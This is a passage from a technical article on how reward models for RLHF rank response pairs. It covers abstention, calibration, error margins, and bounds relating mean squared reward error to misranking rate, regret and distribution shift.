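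Even so, a reward model can be much more accurate on the pairs it ranks if it abstains when the predicted gap is small. With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, a model that ranks only the half of pairs with the largest predicted gaps gets 98% of them right, compared with 85% when it ranks every pair.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *WildReward* with a reward model they had trained on users' reactions to chatbot responses, which gives scores from 1 to 4. The two versions of the model were 77.0% and 78.4% accurate on the normal setting of RM-Bench. When the researchers dropped pairs with a predicted gap below 0.2, about half of the pairs remained, and accuracy rose to 87%. Based on the accuracy across all pairs, the Gaussian model would predict 90% to 92%. The actual gain may have been smaller because some errors were systematic, so that the reward model sometimes predicted a large gap in the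 wrong direction.

### Is the confidence justified?

The Bradley–Terry formula turns each predicted gap into a probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, such as 73% for a gap of 1. A reward model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often people actually prefer the higher-scoring response.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) compared reward models' accuracy with the accuracy their score gaps predicted. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so their rankings were right more often than the score gaps implied. Accuracy was also lower on pairs in which both responses had high scores, likely in part because two good responses tend to be closer in quality. As training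 improves a policy, its reward model may therefore face harder pairs.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. Evaluators group predictions by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighting by group size. Peng and colleagues used half of their pairs to fit a logistic curve that converts predicted gaps to probabilities, then tested it on the other half. The error was 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, an older reward model. Krack and colleagues got an error of 4.3% when they rescaled the predicted gaps by a single number, and 0.1% when they fitted a more flexible increasing curve.

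*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that more accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated on RewardBench 2, though the correlation is imperfect. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a baseline with 69.6% accuracy on RewardBench had a calibration error of 26.7%, while the best trained model had 90.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 5.2%. But neither property guarantees the other. For example, tripling all of a well-calibrated model's scores would make it badly overconfident without changing how it ranks responses.

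### What to do with uncertain pairs

A reward model that abstains on some pairs needs another way to decide them. Zhu and colleagues used a slower judgment by the same model. Their model, CAMEL, is a language model that reads two responses and answers A or B. Its confidence is the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, which corresponds to the predicted gap in the Bradley–Terry model. If the difference is at least 5, or odds of about 148 to 1, CAMEL keeps its first answer. Otherwise it writes a short reflection and answers again. On RM-Bench, CAMEL was 74.8% accurate without reflection, 81.9% with reflection on uncertain pairs and 84.2% with reflection on every pair. Reflecting only on uncertain pairs achieved about three quarters of the gain from reflecting on every pair.

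A reward model's confidence in its rankings can also guide the choice of training data. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters and used them to sort unlabeled pairs. They added the predicted gap to a second measure of confidence, based on how well the model could predict the text of each response. They put pairs with a high total into the training set, held those in the middle for a later round, and rewrote responses in those with a low total to make the contrast clearer.

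The predicted gap alone does not show how well the training data covered the topic. A gap of 1 between two recipes may be more reliable than a gap of 1 between two legal arguments if the training data contained far more recipes. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates reward models that estimate a range of plausible rewards for each response. It counts a ranking as confident only if the two ranges do not overlap, so two pairs can have the same predicted gap when only one of them has a confident ranking.

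A reward model can predict a large gap between two equally correct responses, and no threshold on the predicted gap can rule out such errors. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers. A Skywork reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. The predicted gap is 18, although the true gap is zero because both answers are correct. Jack Sock, who did not win, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

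In another analysis, quality levels are evenly spaced and errors are spread uniformly up to half a level in either direction, so the errors never misrank two responses of different quality. If an evaluator treats predicted gaps smaller than half a level as ties, 75% of true ties count as ties, but so do 12.5% of pairs that are one level apart. Raising the cutoff correctly identifies more true ties but also treats more real differences as ties.

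### How large are the mistakes?

In a misranked pair, the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of each mistake by this predicted gap, the error margin.

They trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rated each comparison on a scale from −3 to 3, and compared them. The first used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores the strength of the preference. On any one pair, this loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, even if the annotator thought the chosen response was only slightly better. The second model learned thresholds that divide the predicted gap into ranges, one for each rating. Its loss rises if the predicted gap for a "slightly better" pair moves into the range for a stronger preference.

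| Result on RewardBench | Bradley–Terry loss | Loss with learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Misranked pairs | 433 | 282 |
| Mean error margin | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest error margin | about 20 | about 2.5 |

The number of mistakes fell by 35%, so ranking did improve on this benchmark. The 87% fall in the mean error margin is harder to interpret because each reward model has its own score scale. Dividing all of the first model's scores by 7.6 would also reduce its mean error margin to 0.50, without correcting any mistakes. Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds during training to keep them from growing without limit, which also keeps the scores small. The smaller scale therefore probably explains some of the fall in error margins.

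A fairer comparison would divide the mean error margin by the mean predicted gap over all pairs. This ratio does not depend on the units of the scores, and in the Gaussian model with σ = 1 and s = 0.5 it is 0.45/1.26, or 0.36.

A separate test gives better evidence that the second method captures the strength of preferences. On 448 new comparisons from HelpSteer2, its prediction was within one level of the annotators' rating 72.5% of the time. The researchers also trained a reward model with a loss from *Llama 2* that requires a larger predicted gap for stronger preferences, then fitted thresholds to it. That model's prediction was within one level only 48.7% of the time.

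The harm from misranking two responses depends on the true gap between them, while the error margin measures how confidently the model misranks them. Scoring Djokovic 18 points above Farah does the user no harm, but scoring Sock half a point above Farah gives the user a wrong answer. In the Gaussian example, misranked pairs have a mean true gap of 0.40, versus 1.13 for all pairs, so the typical mistake does much less harm than a random choice between two very different responses could.

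## How does error in the estimated reward bound the share of misranked pairs?

The Gaussian model gives exact misranking rates, but only for one pattern of errors. A guarantee has to hold for any pattern, so it can depend only on a limit on the errors' size.

Let y be the better response of a pair and y′ the worse one, with errors e and e′. The learned lead of y is Δ + e − e′. Count the pair as misranked if this lead is zero or negative, so that a learned tie is a mistake. Then

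a pair is misranked exactly when e′ − e ≥ Δ.

Two responses with equal true rewards have no right order, so such a pair never counts as misranked.

### If every error is small

Suppose that no response has an error larger than ε in either direction. Then e′ − e is at most 2ε, and the reward model ranks every pair with a gap above 2ε correctly. This gives the uniform bound:

misranking rate ≤ P[0 < Δ ≤ 2ε].

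If 90% of pairs have a gap above 2ε, ranking accuracy is at least 90%.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If ε = 0.5 and two responses have true rewards of 0.98 and 0, the gap between them is just below 2ε. Errors of −0.5 and +0.5 change these rewards to scores of 0.48 and 0.50, which reverses the order. The two errors average zero, so the reversal isn't caused by a constant added to both scores.

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes no ranking, but it can change how many pairs the bound covers. The four answers about the blue sky had errors of +0.5, +0.2, +0.5 and −1.2 after subtracting the average. The largest error is 1.2 in size, so the bound covers only the one pair of the six with a gap above 2.4. Adding 0.35 to all four scores reduces the largest error to 0.85, and the bound then covers the three pairs with gaps above 1.7. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 50%, compared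 with an actual accuracy of 83%. In general, the best constant makes 2ε equal to the difference between the highest and lowest error on the prompt.

*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses an earlier, closely related argument for classification. It studies rules that estimate the probability of a "yes" label and answer "yes" when the estimate is at least 1/2. Such a rule can give the wrong answer only where the true probability is within the estimation error of 1/2. Ranking a pair is the same kind of problem, except that the threshold is a tie between the two rewards and each response's reward has its own estimation error.

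In the uniform bound, a single strange response determines ε. A language model can produce more responses than anyone could check, and a reward model probably has a very large error on at least one of them. The average error is much easier to estimate.

### If the average squared error is small

Fix a gap threshold γ. If the reward model misranks a pair with a gap of at least γ, then e′ − e ≥ γ, and therefore (e − e′)² ≥ γ². Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen: a quantity that is never negative and has mean m can reach a value k in at most a fraction m/k of cases. So

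P[misranked and Δ ≥ γ] ≤ E[(e − e′)²]/γ².

When the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution, the mean of (e − e′)² is twice the variance of the error. The variance is at most the mean squared error (MSE), and equals it if the constant removed from each prompt is the average error. This gives the mean-square bound:

P[misranked and Δ ≥ γ] ≤ 2·MSE/γ².

With an MSE of 0.01, at most 8% of all pairs can both have a gap of at least γ = 0.5 and be misranked.

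The constant 2 is the smallest that works for every reward model. Suppose half of the responses have true reward γ, the other half have true reward 0, and the reward model scores every response γ/2. Every error then has size γ/2, so the MSE is γ²/4 and the bound is 1/2. Half of all pairs contain one response of each kind, and the model ties them all. These ties count as misrankings, so the share of misranked pairs equals the bound.

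A few large errors can make the bound useless even if they cause no misrankings. Over the six pairs of blue-sky answers, the average of (e − e′)² is 1.32. (This is more than twice the MSE of 0.495 because no pair contains the same answer twice.) At γ = 1 the bound is therefore 132%, although the model correctly ranks every pair with a gap of at least 1. Most of the 1.32 comes from the harmless error on answer D.

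Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, prove a similar result for a different use of learned scores. In offline optimization, an engineer searches for a good design, such as a DNA sequence or a robot's body, using only a fixed set of past measurements. A model learns to predict a design's value, and the engineer picks designs that the model scores highly. Lyu and colleagues compare designs close to the best possible value with all the others. If every such pair has a gap of at least γ, their Lemma 6 states that

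misranking rate ≤ (4/γ²)·(R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the MSEs on the near-optimal designs and on the rest. Their proof notes that if e and e′ differ by γ, at least one of them must be γ/2 or larger, and then applies Markov's inequality to each error separately. Applying it to the difference instead, and using (e − e′)² ≤ 2e² + 2e′², replaces the 4 with a 2. That is the best possible constant here: if all gaps equal γ and the errors are −γ/2 on the near-optimal designs and +γ/2 on the others, the model ties every pair and the improved bound is exactly 100%. For two independent draws from one distribution, Lemma 6 would give 8·MSE/γ², four times the bound above.

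The assumption that every gap is at least γ is strong, because a design just inside the near-optimal group and one just outside it can have almost the same value. It holds only if a range of values between the two groups contains no designs. Lyu and colleagues also argue from their result that training on rankings is better than training to minimize squared error, especially when γ is small. But a small γ only makes the upper bound large, which doesn't show that a model trained on squared error misranks more pairs.

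Their work illustrates that all bounds of this kind require an MSE averaged over the responses that make up the pairs. They trained a model with squared error on the worst 60% of designs for a standard test function with three peaks. Its predictions were too flat and missed some of the best regions. A low MSE on the training designs would have guaranteed nothing about pairs that contained the best designs. Similarly, if a language model policy produces some responses up to ten times as often as the distribution on which a developer measured the MSE, the MSE on the policy's own responses can be up to ten times as large, and so can the bound.

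### Choosing the threshold

The mean-square bound ignores pairs with a gap below γ. In the worst case the reward model misranks all of them, so

misranking rate ≤ P[0 < Δ < γ] + 2·MSE/γ².

The bound holds for every γ, so we can choose the value that makes the right side smallest. Raising γ counts more close pairs as misranked, while lowering it lets smaller errors reverse the remaining pairs. As the reward model's MSE falls, errors become less likely to reverse pairs with small gaps, so γ should fall too.

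Among pairs with a gap of at least γ, the misranking rate is at most 2·MSE/γ² divided by the share of all pairs that have such a gap. If the MSE is 0.01 and 80% of pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, the reward model ranks at least 90% of those pairs correctly.

### The margin condition

To see how fast the bound falls as the reward model improves, we need to know how many pairs are close. A margin condition supplies this. It assumes that for some constants C and a, and every t > 0,

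P[0 < Δ ≤ t] ≤ C·t^a.

A larger exponent a means fewer close pairs when t is small. Halving t halves the limit on the share of pairs closer than t when a = 1, and cuts it to a quarter when a = 2. When a = 0 and C = 1, the condition is always true. Audibert and Tsybakov use the same condition for classification, with the distance between a probability and 1/2 in place of the reward gap.

Under the margin condition, the misranking rate is at most C·γ^a + 2·MSE/γ². Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives the best threshold,

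γ = (4·MSE/(aC))^(1/(a+2)),

and substituting it back gives

misranking rate ≤ C(1 + a/2)·(4·MSE/(aC))^(a/(a+2)).

The bound is therefore of order MSE^(a/(a+2)). With a = 1, the exponent is 1/3, so the MSE has to fall by a factor of 8 to halve the bound. With a = 2, the exponent is 1/2, so the MSE has to fall by only a factor of 4. In the limiting case where no pair has a gap between 0 and γ, the misranking rate is at most 2·MSE/γ², and halving the MSE halves the bound.

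If both responses are independent draws from the same policy, and their true rewards have a continuous distribution, a can't exceed 1. When the rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can divide this range into 1/t intervals of width t. Two independent responses fall into the same interval with probability at least t, whatever the distribution, so even if the rewards are spread evenly, at least a share t of pairs have a gap of t or less.

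This limit doesn't apply to two kinds of pairs. If the true reward is 1 for a right answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one, every pair that isn't a true tie has a gap of 1, and the misranking rate is at most 2·MSE. Benchmarks can also use pairs with a clear winner, as RewardBench does, so that small gaps are rare. A guarantee for such a benchmark doesn't extend to pairs sampled from a policy, where small gaps are common.

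### How loose is the bound?

The Gaussian model provides a test of the bound, because its true misranking rate is known. With σ = 1, errors of standard deviation s have an MSE of s². The share of pairs with a gap below γ is 2Φ(γ/√2) − 1, and adding 2s²/γ² gives the bound on the share of misranked pairs.

| Error s | Best threshold γ | Bound on misranking rate | Actual misranking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
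| 0.5 | 1.44 | 93% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 35% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 7.5% | 0.32% |

With s = 0.5, the reward model ranks 85% of pairs correctly, but the bound guarantees only 7%. The bound on the share of misranked pairs is about 11 times the true share with s = 0.1 and about 24 times with s = 0.01, so it gets looser relative to the true share as the reward model improves. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy with this bound requires an s of about 0.015, but the model actually reaches 90% with s = 0.325, where the MSE is about 450 times as large.

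In the row with s = 0.1, the 35% is the sum of two parts. Pairs with a gap below 0.42 contribute 23%, because the bound counts all of them as misranked, although the reward model ranks about 86% of them correctly. Markov's inequality contributes the other 11%, which is its upper limit on the share of pairs that are misranked and have a gap above 0.42. The actual share is about 0.003%, because an error difference of 0.42 is three standard deviations from zero. Markov's inequality uses only the MSE, so its limit must also hold for a reward model whose only errors are a few of exactly the harmful size.

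If the errors are normal, we can replace Markov's inequality with the exact probability that e′ − e is at least γ. The best threshold then falls to about 0.25, and the bound drops from 35% to 18%. Most of that 18% comes from counting every close pair as misranked.

Audibert and Tsybakov show that the same problem arises for classifiers, where a bound based on mean squared error gives too slow a rate of improvement under a margin condition. They instead divide the cases into layers by distance from the decision boundary, with each layer reaching twice as far as the one before. If large estimation errors are exponentially rare at every point, misclassifications become rare so quickly in the outer layers that the layers near the boundary dominate the total. For ranking, the same argument gives a misranking rate of order s^a. With a = 1, this is proportional to s, as in the last column of the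 table for small s.

Audibert and Tsybakov's result may not hold for a particular trained reward model. They assume that, for almost every input, large errors are rare across random draws of the training data. A trained reward model has a fixed error on each response, and it may have learned a bias that affects exactly the responses a policy tends to produce. Its error on those responses can then be large even if the average error over many possible training sets is low.

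Without such an assumption, the exponent a/(a + 2) can be the best possible. One example is a benchmark in which every response appears in only one pair, with a reward model that reverses every pair with a gap of at most γ and makes no other errors. Reversing a pair requires an error difference only slightly larger than its gap, so if the share of pairs with a gap of at most γ is C·γ^a, the average of (e − e′)² is at most about C·γ^(a+2). The misranking rate is C·γ^a, which is at least of the same order as that average to the power a/(a + 2). The mean-square bound is loose in the Gaussian model because that model's errors aren't concentrated on the close pairs.

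### Close rivals for every response

Drawing responses independently from a policy limits this worst case, because each response appears in many pairs. An error that reverses a response's order with one response of similar reward may leave its order with all others unchanged. To use this, we need a margin condition for every response y: at most a share C·t^a of other responses have a true reward within t of y's, not counting exact ties.

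If the reward model misranks a pair, then |e| + |e′| ≥ Δ, so at least one of the two errors is Δ/2 or larger. Consider a response with error e. Its error can be this large relative to the gap only for rivals within 2|e| of it, which are at most a share C·(2|e|)^a of all responses. Averaging over responses, and counting both members of the pair, gives

misranking rate ≤ 2C·E[(2|e|)^a].

With a = 1, this is 4C·E|e|, which is at most 4C·√MSE. The bound is now of order MSE^(1/2) instead of MSE^(1/3), so halving it requires reducing the MSE by a factor of 4 instead of 8. In the Gaussian model with σ = 1, the bound is 25% for s = 0.1 and 2.5% for s = 0.01. Both are about eight times the true rate, so the ratio of the bound to the true rate no longer grows as s falls. For s = 0.5, however, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is even less useful than the 93% in the table.

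Theorists of ranking have long used conditions of this kind. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, study problems such as ordering documents by the probability η(x) that document x is relevant. They require the average of |η(x) − η(X′)|^(−α) over a random second document X′ to stay below a constant c for every x. Very small gaps make this average large, so the requirement limits how many documents can have nearly the same probability of relevance as x. Markov's inequality then gives the condition above, with C = c and a = α. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) also assumes a low-noise condition that holds for every item, and uses it to tighten bounds on the ranking error of scores based on estimated probabilities.

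The condition is fairly mild. Clémençon and colleagues show that their version holds for every α below 1 if the probabilities η(X) have a bounded density, which keeps them from concentrating at one value. If the rewards have a density of at most B, the share within t of any given reward is at most 2Bt, so the condition holds with a = 1 and C = 2B. If a policy's responses are nearly all of the same quality, as may happen late in training, B is large and the bound is weak even if the MSE is small.

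### Weighting mistakes by their gap

All of these bounds need to know how many pairs are close, because a misranked pair counts fully even if its gap is tiny. Weighting each mistake by its gap removes the need. On a misranked pair Δ ≤ e′ − e, so the gap is never larger than |e − e′|. Averaging over all pairs, with zero for those in the right order, gives the gap-weighted bound:

E[Δ·1{misranked}] ≤ E|e − e′| ≤ √(2·MSE),

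where 1{misranked} is 1 if the reward model misranks the pair and 0 otherwise. The second inequality assumes independent draws, as before. No margin condition appears.

If the reward model chooses which response to keep from each pair, the left side is the average true reward lost compared with always keeping the better response.

In the Gaussian model with σ = 1 and s = 0.1, the bound on this loss is 0.11. The average gap is 1.13, so the reward model loses at most a tenth of what it would lose by ranking every pair wrong. In relative terms, this guarantee is considerably stronger than the mean-square bound on the misranking rate, which was 35% for the same reward model. The bound on lost reward is still well above the actual loss of 0.003, because E|e − e′| counts every error, including those on pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

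Clémençon and colleagues derive the same weighting. They define ranking risk as the probability of ordering two random items against their labels, for example by placing an irrelevant document above a relevant one. Because labels are partly random, even the best possible ranking has some risk. They show that the excess over this minimum equals the average of the probability gap |η(X) − η(X′)| over all pairs, with correctly ordered pairs counted as zero. This excess risk is therefore a misranking rate weighted by the gap. It can be close to zero while the plain misranking rate is high, if nearly all of the mistakes are on close pairs.

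### From pairs to the top-scored response

Reward models are often used to pick one response from several. The regret of that choice is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the one the model scores highest, averaged over prompts. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound this regret for reward models trained on comparisons in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*.

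Luo and colleagues place a margin condition on people's preferences. For each alternative response, the share of prompts on which people prefer the best response to it with probability at most 1/2 + t must be no more than a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), for some α between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when the rewards of two responses differ by t, people prefer the better one with probability at most 1/2 + t/4. A small reward gap therefore always means an unclear preference, so if unclear preferences are rare, small gaps must be rare too. They conclude that the gap between the best response and the runner-up satisfies a margin condition with exponent a = α/(1 − α). This exponent can exceed 1 even when rewards are continuous, because the condition involves only one gap per prompt.

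Theorem 2.5 of their paper then gives

regret ≤ c₁·(‖r̂ − r*‖²)^(1/(3−2α)),

and Corollary 2.6, which needs no margin condition, gives

regret ≤ c₂·(‖r̂ − r*‖²)^(1/3).

The norm ‖r̂ − r*‖² is the sum of squared errors over all possible responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. With K responses, it is K times the ordinary MSE. The constants c₁ and c₂ also grow with K, so these results are most useful when the reward model chooses from a short, fixed list. If the possible responses include every text a language model could write, K is so large that the bounds are meaningless.

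A short argument improves on Corollary 2.6. Let y* be the best response and ŷ the one with the highest score. Since r̂(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*), the true reward lost is

r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) ≤ e(ŷ) − e(y*) ≤ |e(ŷ)| + |e(y*)|.

The sum of these two absolute errors is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of squared errors over all responses. Averaging over prompts gives

regret ≤ √2·(‖r̂ − r*‖²)^(1/2).

When the error is small, an exponent of 1/2 gives a smaller bound than an exponent of 1/3. If the squared norm is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01 and its cube root is 0.046. The elementary bound also has a constant that doesn't depend on the number of responses. Theorem 2.5 has an exponent larger than 1/2 only if α > 1/2, which means a > 1. Even though the elementary bound doesn't use the margin condition, it is better for small errors when the margin condition is weaker than this.

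Luo and colleagues' bound is loose because their proof replaces the regret with the largest possible reward when the errors on a prompt are large. The regret on any prompt is at most the sum of the two errors that caused the wrong choice, and keeping those errors in the calculation gives a better exponent. Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, had already proved such a bound for medicine, where a rule picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome for each patient. Their exponent on the MSE is (1 + a)/(2 + a), or 1/(2 − α) in Luo and colleagues' notation.

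| Margin exponent a | α | No margin condition | Luo and colleagues | Qian and Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| No small gaps | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Qian and Murphy's exponents are larger than Luo and colleagues' in every row but the last. Audibert and Tsybakov obtained the same exponent, (1 + a)/(2 + a), for classifiers, and *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the formula to averages of other powers of the error. But Qian and Murphy require every treatment to have some minimum probability in the data, and their constant grows as that minimum shrinks. Most responses from a language model have a tiny probability, so Qian and Murphy's result, too, fits a short list of candidates better than open-ended text.

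Luo and colleagues also bound how often the reward model picks the wrong response, with exponent α/(3 − 2α) = a/(a + 3). The threshold argument for pairs also applies here and gives a larger exponent. If the best response leads by more than γ, a wrong choice requires the errors on the chosen and best responses to satisfy |e(ŷ)| + |e(y*)| > γ. Markov's inequality then gives the exponent a/(a + 2), the same as for pairs. With a = 1, that is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

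To test how unclear preferences affect regret, Luo and colleagues simulated prompts with two possible responses and trained reward models on 16,384 comparisons. They replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 on 10% to 80% of the comparisons. Regret rose with the share of altered comparisons and varied more from run to run. This supports their advice to collect clear preferences, but it doesn't test the exponent in their theorem, because the true rewards in the test set stayed the same, and so did α and the gaps between the best response and its alternative. Regret rose because the less informative labels made the learned rewards less accurate, which increased ‖r̂ − r*‖².

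## Can small reward error go with poor ranking, or large error with perfect ranking?

Both can happen. The bounds on misranking depend on both the estimation error and the reward gaps. Without knowing the gaps, we can't determine the ranking accuracy from the error, or the error from the ranking accuracy.

### Perfect ranking with a large error

Suppose a reward model multiplies every true reward by 100. The four answers about the blue sky, with true rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, then score 200, 100, 80 and −100. All six pairs stay in order, so accuracy is 100%. But the mean squared error (MSE) is about 11,500, even after removing the shared constant.

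A learned reward ψ(r*) ranks every pair correctly if ψ is strictly increasing, because r*(y) > r*(y′) then implies ψ(r*(y)) > ψ(r*(y′)). Sriraman and Block use ψ(t) = ct in Appendix A of their paper. The MSE is then (c − 1)² times the average of r*², so it grows without limit as c grows, while the share of misranked pairs stays at zero.

Training on comparisons should prevent such extreme cases, since the Bradley–Terry model determines the scale of the rewards, but large gaps are hard to measure from comparisons. Under that model, people prefer the better response 99.75% of the time at a gap of 6 and 99.97% of the time at a gap of 8, and it takes thousands of labels to tell these rates apart. A reward model can easily predict a gap of 8 where the true gap is 6 and still rank every such pair correctly.

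### Small error with poor ranking

Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, and a reward model swaps the two rewards. Each error is 0.01 in size, so the MSE is 0.0001, but the accuracy is zero.

Small error can go with poor ranking even when the rewards vary widely, as a construction by Sriraman and Block shows. With probability p, the policy produces an excellent response with the maximum reward. Otherwise it produces a poor one, whose reward is spread evenly between 0 and ε/2. The reward model adds ε to each true reward or subtracts ε from it, depending on a coin flip, so the MSE is exactly ε². For two poor responses, the coins differ half of the time. The errors then differ by 2ε, which is more than any gap between poor responses, so the coins decide the order and it is wrong half of the time. The reward model therefore misranks at least (1 − p)²/4 of all pairs, however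 small ε is.

With a maximum reward of 1, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the MSE is 0.0001, or about 0.1% of the variance of the true rewards. This is an excellent fit by the usual standards of regression, but the reward model misranks 20% of pairs.

A real reward model gives the same response the same score every time, but such a fixed function can rank responses even worse than random scoring does. If it scores excellent responses correctly and gives a poor response with reward u the score ε/2 − u, it reverses the order of every pair of poor responses. With the same numbers, it misranks 81% of all pairs, even though its MSE is below 0.00001.

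Both constructions put most responses in a narrow range of quality, so each ranking mistake loses almost no quality. In the second, the responses in a misranked pair differ in quality by at most 0.005.

### Pairwise error or squared error?

Sriraman and Block argue that pairwise error, the misranking rate with ties counted as one half, is a better measure of a reward model than squared error. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes squared error, but not pairwise error or the response that best-of-N sampling picks. Comparisons also rarely come with the numerical rewards needed to measure squared error. And the goal is often a high win rate, the probability that people prefer a policy's response to a reference policy's. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that learning the reward up to an increasing transformation is enough for choosing among sampled responses.

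The argument is convincing for that use, but it doesn't extend to RLHF, which penalizes moving away from the starting policy. There, multiplying the scores by 100 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty by 100. The size of the scores also determines how far each step of the search moves, so Lyu and colleagues rescale their learned scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before searching for good designs.

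An increasing transformation of the rewards can change which of two policies has the higher average reward. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. One policy returns the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, for an average reward of 0.73. Another always returns the third response, for an average of 0.69. Taking the square root of every reward leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged, but the averages become 0.49 and 0.83, so the second policy now has the higher average. Under the original rewards, the second policy has a 50.5% chance of beating the first, so the policy with the higher average reward has the slightly lower win rate.

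The main argument for squared error is that it reflects how much reward a mistake can lose. Suppose one response in a thousand solves a problem, failures are worth 0, and a reward model scores all failures at 0 and solutions just below 0. The model misranks only the pairs with exactly one solution, which are 0.2% of all pairs, but picking the highest-scoring response almost never finds a solution. The MSE is about 0.001 if a solution is worth 1 and about 10 if it is worth 100, but the misranking rate is 0.2% in both cases.

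Sriraman and Block prove a general version of this limitation in their Proposition 3. A reward model gives the top score to a tenth of all responses and 0 to the rest. Most of the top group is equally valuable, but some of it, 0.1% of all responses, is worthless. The scores don't show which responses are worthless, so for any method of choosing a response, they could be the top-scoring ones it selects most often. Compared with a policy that returns only the valuable responses, the method then loses at least 1% of the value of a good response, although the pairwise error is below 0.1%. This loss can be as large as we like in absolute terms if a good response is valuable enough, but it is still only 1% in relative terms, so the result matters most when a few responses are worth far more than the others.

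Squared error does give a guarantee in units of reward. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare a policy's average learned reward with its average true reward. Let w(x, y) be how many times as likely a prompt and response are under the new policy as in the reward model's training data. The average error under the new policy is the average of w·e over the training data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

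|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ √(E[w²])·√MSE,

where both averages on the right are over the training data. If the policy hasn't changed, w = 1 everywhere, and an MSE of 0.01 guarantees that the average is off by at most 0.1. No ranking accuracy below 100% implies a limit of this kind, and not even perfect accuracy does.

Preference labels usually aren't enough to determine the MSE, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons also leave an additive constant undetermined for each prompt, so only the difference between two policies' average rewards is meaningful.

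The gap-weighted misranking rate, E[Δ·1{misranked}], combines some advantages of both measures. Rescaling the learned scores doesn't change it, and it gives more weight to misranked pairs with a larger true reward gap Δ. Calculating it requires knowing the true gaps.

### When the responses change

Both kinds of error are averages over a particular distribution of responses, and training or selection changes that distribution. Suppose every pair is at most C times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. The misranking rate is the total probability of the misranked pairs, so

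new misranking rate ≤ C × old misranking rate.

If a reward model misranks 2% of the old pairs and C = 5, it misranks at most 10% of the new ones. The error rate reaches 10% if every misranked pair becomes five times as likely.

Best-of-N sampling can make a response at most N times as likely, because the response has to be one of the N samples. If both responses in a pair come from independent rounds of best-of-N, the pair can become up to N² times as likely. With N = 4, a misranking rate of 1% could rise to 16%. With N = 10, the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the misranking rate.

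The misranking rate can grow by nearly the full factor of N² that the proof allows. Suppose a reward model misranks only pairs in which both responses are in its top-scoring 1%. Two random responses are both in this group 0.01% of the time. If each response is instead the highest-scoring of N = 10, it is in the group 9.6% of the time, so both are in it 0.91% of the time, or 91 times as often. If mistakes are equally common among those pairs under both distributions, the misranking rate also grows 91-fold.

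MSE is an average over single responses, so it and the mean-square bound each grow at most N-fold. Knowing the squared error is therefore an advantage when N is large, if the errors are small enough for the bound to be useful.

After reinforcement learning, the largest probability ratio can be enormous. If training raises the probability of each word in a 500-word response by 2%, the response becomes about 20,000 times as likely. Sriraman and Block note that a uniform limit on such ratios is unrealistic for long responses, and their Lemma 4 avoids one. For a policy π, a reference policy π_ref and any M ≥ 1,

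|true win rate − win rate under r̂| ≤ M·(pairwise error) + E_M,

where both win rates are against π_ref, the pairwise error is for pairs from π_ref, and E_M is the probability that π assigns to responses in excess of M times their probability under π_ref. For example, if the pairwise error is 0.1% and only 1% of π's probability is above the limit for M = 20, the win rate under the reward model is off by at most 3 percentage points.

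Tang and colleagues use the average of w² instead of its maximum, and separate changes in the prompts from changes in the policy. If users send only half of the kinds of prompts in the training data, each equally often, the change in prompts contributes a factor of √2. If the policy also narrows to an eighth of its former responses to each prompt, spread evenly, that contributes √8. The combined factor is 4, so with a root mean squared error of 0.05, the average reward could be off by as much as 0.2.

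### A mismatch term for ranking

Lyu and colleagues include the change of distribution directly in a bound on ranking error for offline optimization. Their target pairs each contain a near-optimal design and a worse one, while the training pairs contain only designs already measured. Theorem 5 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a class Θ satisfies

target misranking rate ≤ training misranking rate + 2R + 3√(log(1/δ)/(2m)) + mismatch.

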